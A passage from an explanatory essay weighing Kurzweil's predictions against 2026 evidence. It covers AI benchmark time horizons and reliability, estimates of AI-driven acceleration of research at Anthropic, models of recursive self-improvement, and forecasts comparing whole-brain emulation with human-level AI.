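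ARC Prize also compared the number of actions Astra and people needed. It had tested about 500 members of the public and took the median among those who finished each level. In the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. The common claim that people learn from far less experience than machines no longer held on these games, if one ignores Astra's vast prior training. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

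METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which a model should succeed half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, but had too few long tasks to measure beyond that reliably.

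*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, presents a harder set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

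### Reliability, long tasks and judgement

A 50% horizon describes a model that fails half the time. At 80% reliability, Mythos Preview's horizon was only about 4 hours, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The drop was steeper for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, from about 12 hours to 1 hour 10 minutes. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which can take this form:

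P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6, which gives a 95% horizon of five minutes. That is an extrapolation, and METR says it would need many more tasks to measure very high reliability. But the estimate shows why a model with a long 50% horizon may still need constant checking.

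Some of the failures happen on every attempt, so trying again helps with only some tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since each is self-contained and a program can score the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) succeed at the company's own research work. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code for running models. Although these are OpenAI's own estimates, they are less favorable than the benchmark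 results.

Naam calculates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times higher, by his calculation. The exact ratios are uncertain, because he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and inferred the benchmark estimates from a general capability index. METR's human testers were also new to each task, whereas a company's researchers know their own code and so finish the same job faster. Even so, a gap this large is good evidence that the benchmark estimates overstate what agents can do unaided at work.

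Computer use raises further difficulties. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on complete professional workflows across several desktop applications. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that its 108 workflows take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and that agents fail at keeping track of constraints, remembering intermediate information, noticing hidden changes and checking the result. The benchmark scores both full and partial completion, so an agent that met nine of ten requirements in every workflow could score 90% for partial completion and zero for full completion.

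*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports scores that cannot be compared directly with the official baselines. It gave its agent a command line as well as the mouse and keyboard, while most of the baselines had only the graphical interface. It also used the same model configuration for the agent, the simulated user and the evaluator.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of open-ended research by AI. For each of two unpublished AI papers, the researchers gave the central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The people who wrote those papers then reviewed the agent's results as if for a leading conference.

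The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the human authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent.

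Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the questions in their own way. But a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions produced nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better, though METR's November tests suggest that the weakness persists. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

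### Whether AI now speeds up AI research

In the singularity argument, machines take over the work of improving machines after they reach human level. They have begun to help with that work before reaching that level. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, so a large share of AI-led work does not by itself mean a proportionate gain in speed.

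METR, an outside organization, spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. In November, it estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. The available estimates vary widely.

| Estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic | Source of the estimate | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Report on Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | At least 1.5 |
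| Report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | About 1.7 |
| Growth on Anthropic's capability index | METR | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Overall judgement | METR | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| With other companies' models included | METR | 1.4 |
| Individual productivity with the newest model | Anthropic staff | About 12 |

The estimate for Opus 5.5 comes from Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku because METR included unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9.

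METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with wide uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. The two views partly conflict, but a company can spend more on staff and experiments without making its training runs grow faster. Naam also notes that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for part of the period, which fits the lower figure METR found when it included other companies' models.

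Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could help others go faster. That reason is plausible, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

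The staff's twelvefold figure comes from informal polls, and METR treats it as very weak evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, argues that a large gain in individual productivity is nonetheless what one should expect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computation. If these contribute rates a and c, doubling the total while c stays the same requires algorithms to improve 2 + c/a times as fast. This is 3 if the two contribute equally, and 2.5 if computation contributes half as much.
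2. Better algorithms need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, speeding up algorithms by a factor of 2 to 3 requires 4 to 9 times as much work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary gain grows, perhaps to about tenfold by now.

The calculation shows that a tenfold gain for researchers and a twofold gain for the company are compatible. It doesn't confirm either number, because its assumptions are rough and the staff's estimates are unreliable.

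Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is consistent with either view.

### When the feedback would sustain itself

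A doubling of speed is not yet the runaway process that I. J. Good described. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. Their basic condition is:

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, Ȧ is the rate at which researchers improve it, and C is the capability of the models. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The first term reflects how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. The product represents the feedback loop, in which better algorithms make more capable models, which in turn help find better algorithms.

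Suppose the first term is 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.8%. The total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. AI then helps, but progress still slows down unless people add staff or computers. If the total were above 1, each gain would more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding the next.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that self-sustaining acceleration requires research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each point on Epoch AI's capability index. They put the rise since coding agents appeared at roughly 9% per point. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold gain, compared with the fourfold gain required. But the 9% figure is based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and they think the true value has been rising. They published before METR's assessment and do not rule out crossing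 the threshold soon.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models whether each improvement leads to a larger or smaller one in the next development cycle. If each gain were 0.6 times as large as the last, the gains would shrink toward zero, and their total (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 and so on) would approach 2.5 times the first gain. If the ratio were 1.1, the gains would keep growing, though the first few cycles might look unremarkable. The speed of progress alone would therefore not show whether AI had crossed from shrinking gains to growing ones.

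The ratio could also fall if some part of research does not speed up. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues list computing power for experiments, data and human labour as possible bottlenecks. Human labour is on the list because agents may lack the "taste" to choose good research directions, and the rejected papers and useless evaluations suggest that this is a serious possibility. If agents did nine-tenths of research ten times as fast and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, research as a whole would be only about 5.3 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09)), and even infinitely fast agents could not raise that above ten.

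## When brain emulation is expected, and how earlier dates fared

Kurzweil predicted dates for brain science as well as for AI, and some can now be checked. In his 2001 reply to Lanier, he thought it conservative to expect detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, or by 2031. By 2005 he had brought the date forward, saying in an interview quoted by Econlib (2005) that it was conservative to expect effective models of the brain by the mid-2020s.

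The mid-2020s have arrived without such models. The network that predicts activity in a mouse's visual cortex covers only one part of the cortex, and the model of a fly's feeding circuit covers only a few reflexes. A generous judge might still count either one, since Kurzweil did not say how good an "effective" model had to be. The 2001 prediction could still come true, but five years is very little time for a field that has no generally accepted emulation of the worm's 300 neurons.

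Kurzweil may not have made one prediction that appears to have failed. *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, Ganapati's August 2010 story in Wired, reported that Kurzweil thought reverse-engineering the brain might be "only a decade away". Another copy of the story, Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010), gives two decades and a date of 2030. The later date fits his other statements much better, so it is fairer to judge him by that one.

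### Whether scanning doubled every year

Kurzweil's claim of a yearly doubling is hard to test because he applied it to several quantities. In 2001 it was the speed, cost-effectiveness and bandwidth of scanning. In the Econlib interview it was resolution in space and time, and in Computerwoche the amount of data researchers gather about the brain.

Scanner resolution has clearly not kept up. Twenty-one doublings since 2005 would make it two million times finer, so a scanner that resolved one millimetre then would now resolve half a nanometre, about the width of a small molecule. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, puts the best functional MRI at 100 micrometres. That is just over three doublings from a millimetre, or ten if one counts the voxels in a fixed volume.

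The rate of recording has grown faster, but not at Kurzweil's pace. In the Asimov Press essay, Schons says that electrodes in the 1980s could sample about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. Microscopes can now film a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. He calls this a thousandfold gain over forty years, but the gain from his figures is 20,000-fold. The smaller gain means doubling every four years, and the larger one every 2.8 years. Yearly doubling would have produced a trillionfold gain.

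Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and, in his interview with O'Keefe, gave the same date for a working artificial brain. An emulated human brain by then now looks out of reach, but human-level AI is still possible because AI developers do not have to wait for neuroscience.

### From a fly to a mouse to a person

Emulation researchers now plan to start with animals that have fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, bees and small fish. Zanichelli and colleagues think that emulations of these animals could arrive within the decade and that a project would probably cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons estimates that an accurate, well-tested emulation of such a brain would take three to eight years. His estimate assumes that someone pays for it, that software nearly eliminates proofreading, and that recordings soon cover much more of the brain.

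The Allen Institute wrote in a May 2026 article that emulation of a human brain is "likely a few decades away". The article presents the same report that Schons led, which the institute's Anton Arkhipov co-wrote, so it is not an independent forecast.

The table shows how the task grows, with Schons's estimates of cost and date in the last three rows.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
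| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume, compared with a fly's | 1 | 10,000 | 30 million |
| Measurements per second to record every neuron 200 times a second | 28 million | 14 billion | 17 trillion |
| Hardware to run the simplest model neurons | A gaming computer | About 20 GPUs | About 20,000 GPUs |
| Cost of a first emulation | About $100 million | About $1 billion | Tens of billions of dollars |
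| Date | 2029–2034 | 2030s | Late 2040s |
| How far off the estimate could be | Not given | Ten times the cost, ten years later | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

Schons describes his mouse and human figures as optimistic, and they apply only if a small brain is emulated successfully first. With his margin for error, the human date extends from the late 2040s to the 2090s. He also expects the first human emulation to be generic, without any particular person's memories, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains.

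Recording neural activity is the hardest part to scale. Measuring every neuron in a human brain would require about 860,000 times the best current rate. That is nearly twenty more doublings, which at one every 2.8 to four years would take until between 2081 and 2105, even if light could reach the deeper parts of a living brain. Schons's date therefore depends on inferring most neurons' activity from their structure and molecules, an approach he calls speculative and surprisingly underexplored. If it fails, cheaper maps and faster computers will not be enough to meet his date.

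The human budget also assumes that prices will fall. At today's prices for microscopes and storage, Schons estimates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion, more than his estimate for the whole emulation. Even $30 billion would equal sixty years of the world's funding for basic neuroscience, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at roughly $0.5 billion a year. The LessWrong memo suggests that $2–4 billion a year might be more reasonable, which would make $30 billion equal to about eight to fifteen years of funding. Zanichelli and colleagues think a human project would need a coalition of governments, philanthropists and companies on the scale of the Human Genome Project.

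An older forecast, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014), tried to combine these uncertainties by modelling how computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience might advance together. The model draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to produce a range of dates. Sandberg found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if emulation is feasible. The early dates mostly came from runs in which a less detailed model of the brain was sufficient. Schons's estimate is compatible with this, and both depend on how much biological detail an emulation needs, which nobody yet knows.

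### Forecasts of human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI range from the next few years to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters define it differently.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 scenario | AI that does the best programmers' work in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes several tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and a video game | August 2028 |
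| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

The AI Futures Project studies how quickly AI might advance. Its date comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario whose authors thought the milestone would more likely come somewhat later. The milestone is narrower than human-level AI, since an AI that programs superbly might be poor at choosing research directions. In an April 2026 update, the project's Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

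Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from many volunteers. As of July 2026, about 1,800 people had made predictions on the easier question and about 1,900 on the harder one. Kurzweil's date of 2029 falls between the site's dates for the two questions. The harder question includes a robotics task, so AI could transform office work and research before any system met all its requirements.

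The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) in April and May 2026, and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey's definition excludes physical work but requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so slow progress in a single occupation could delay the date by years.

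The institute's dates are also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such AI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the median date of 2050 implies a chance of roughly 40% by then (0.8 × 0.5). In another 2026 publication, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### Whether emulation could come first

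The LessWrong memo argues that emulation will almost certainly arrive after human-level AI. Its author expects human-level AI within twenty years, probably within five to ten, and sees essentially no overlap between that timeline and the dates experts give for emulation. The author used the language model Claude extensively for the calculations and writing, and calls the estimates rough.

Forecasts for brain emulation and AI overlap somewhat. Schons's date for emulation is the late 2040s, close to the Forecasting Research Institute's dates for AI of 2047 and 2050. But Schons's date is optimistic, while the institute's are medians for an unusually strict definition of AI. For emulation to come first, brain science would have to go very well and AI progress would have to slow sharply.

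Schons's own standard requires connections that change, although the memo also suggests that Schons has in mind a brain whose synapses never change. The memo says that such an emulation might behave plausibly only for seconds or minutes. It is more convincing about the difficulty of emulating changes in synapses. Researchers understand fairly well how a neuron responds within milliseconds, but much less about how synapses change over hours and days. The microscopes that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them to watch the same synapse from day to day.

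Researchers could learn these rules by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them in known ways, and measuring their molecules at different times. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what is needed.

The main counter-argument is that AI could greatly speed up this research. Programs already do much of the tracing in brain maps, and better ones could design experiments, fit models and find faster ways to simulate molecules. Schons accepts that AI will help a lot in some areas but doubts that the gains will multiply through dozens of dependent steps. Tissue takes time to prepare however good the software is, and much of the skill comes from years of laboratory practice.

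The memo works through an extreme case, in which superintelligent AI arrives tomorrow and immediately starts work on emulation. Three stages would remain slow, and they would mostly have to happen in order:

1. **Learning the rules (3 to 12 months).** Each batch of neurons needs one to three months to mature, and researchers would need at least one batch to check the results even if simulations replaced most experiments.
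2. **Testing on mice (2 to 4 months).** Researchers would scan a mouse's brain, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with the animal's. Each mistake would cost weeks or months.
3. **Scanning a human brain (2 to 4 months).** Thousands of microscopes would work in parallel. A one-year scan would need about 16,000 of them, and a three-month scan about four times as many.

Together the stages take between 7 and 20 months, close to the memo's summary of 6 months at best and easily more than 12. The individual numbers are guesses, but the calculation suggests that AI could bring emulation forward by decades, though not ahead of human-level AI, because an AI able to shorten the work that much would already be at or above human level.

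Weaker AI might help emulation catch up before then. But the same systems also help AI research, where researchers can test new ideas on a computer without waiting for neurons to grow. AI research also has far more money. According to the memo, a sudden large investment in emulation probably would not close the gap soon, because the field is too small to spend a billion dollars quickly and would need years to train people and build laboratories.

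Some people have still proposed a crash programme. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan presented at a 2023 workshop, including whether barcoding neurons would delay it. Anders Sandberg also gave a talk there on emulation and AI, listed in Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023), with a title ending in "Too Little, Too Late?" A long international halt to AI development could change the order in which AI and emulation arrive, but the memo puts the chance that politics would permit one at only about one in ten.

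Arriving after other AI would matter less if emulations were better or cheaper. The memo estimates that one human emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At $2 per chip per hour, that is $40,000 an hour. The emulation might run up to five times as fast as a person, so an hour of its thought would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional.

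These are current prices, however, and a poor guide to the cost of an emulation built in the 2040s. If computing per dollar grew by 30% a year, the $40,000 would fall to about $210 after twenty years. At the tenfold gain every five years in Kurzweil's chart, it would fall to $4. Other AI systems would get cheaper too, and their developers could change the design to save computation, while an emulation has to keep whatever the brain's behaviour depends on.
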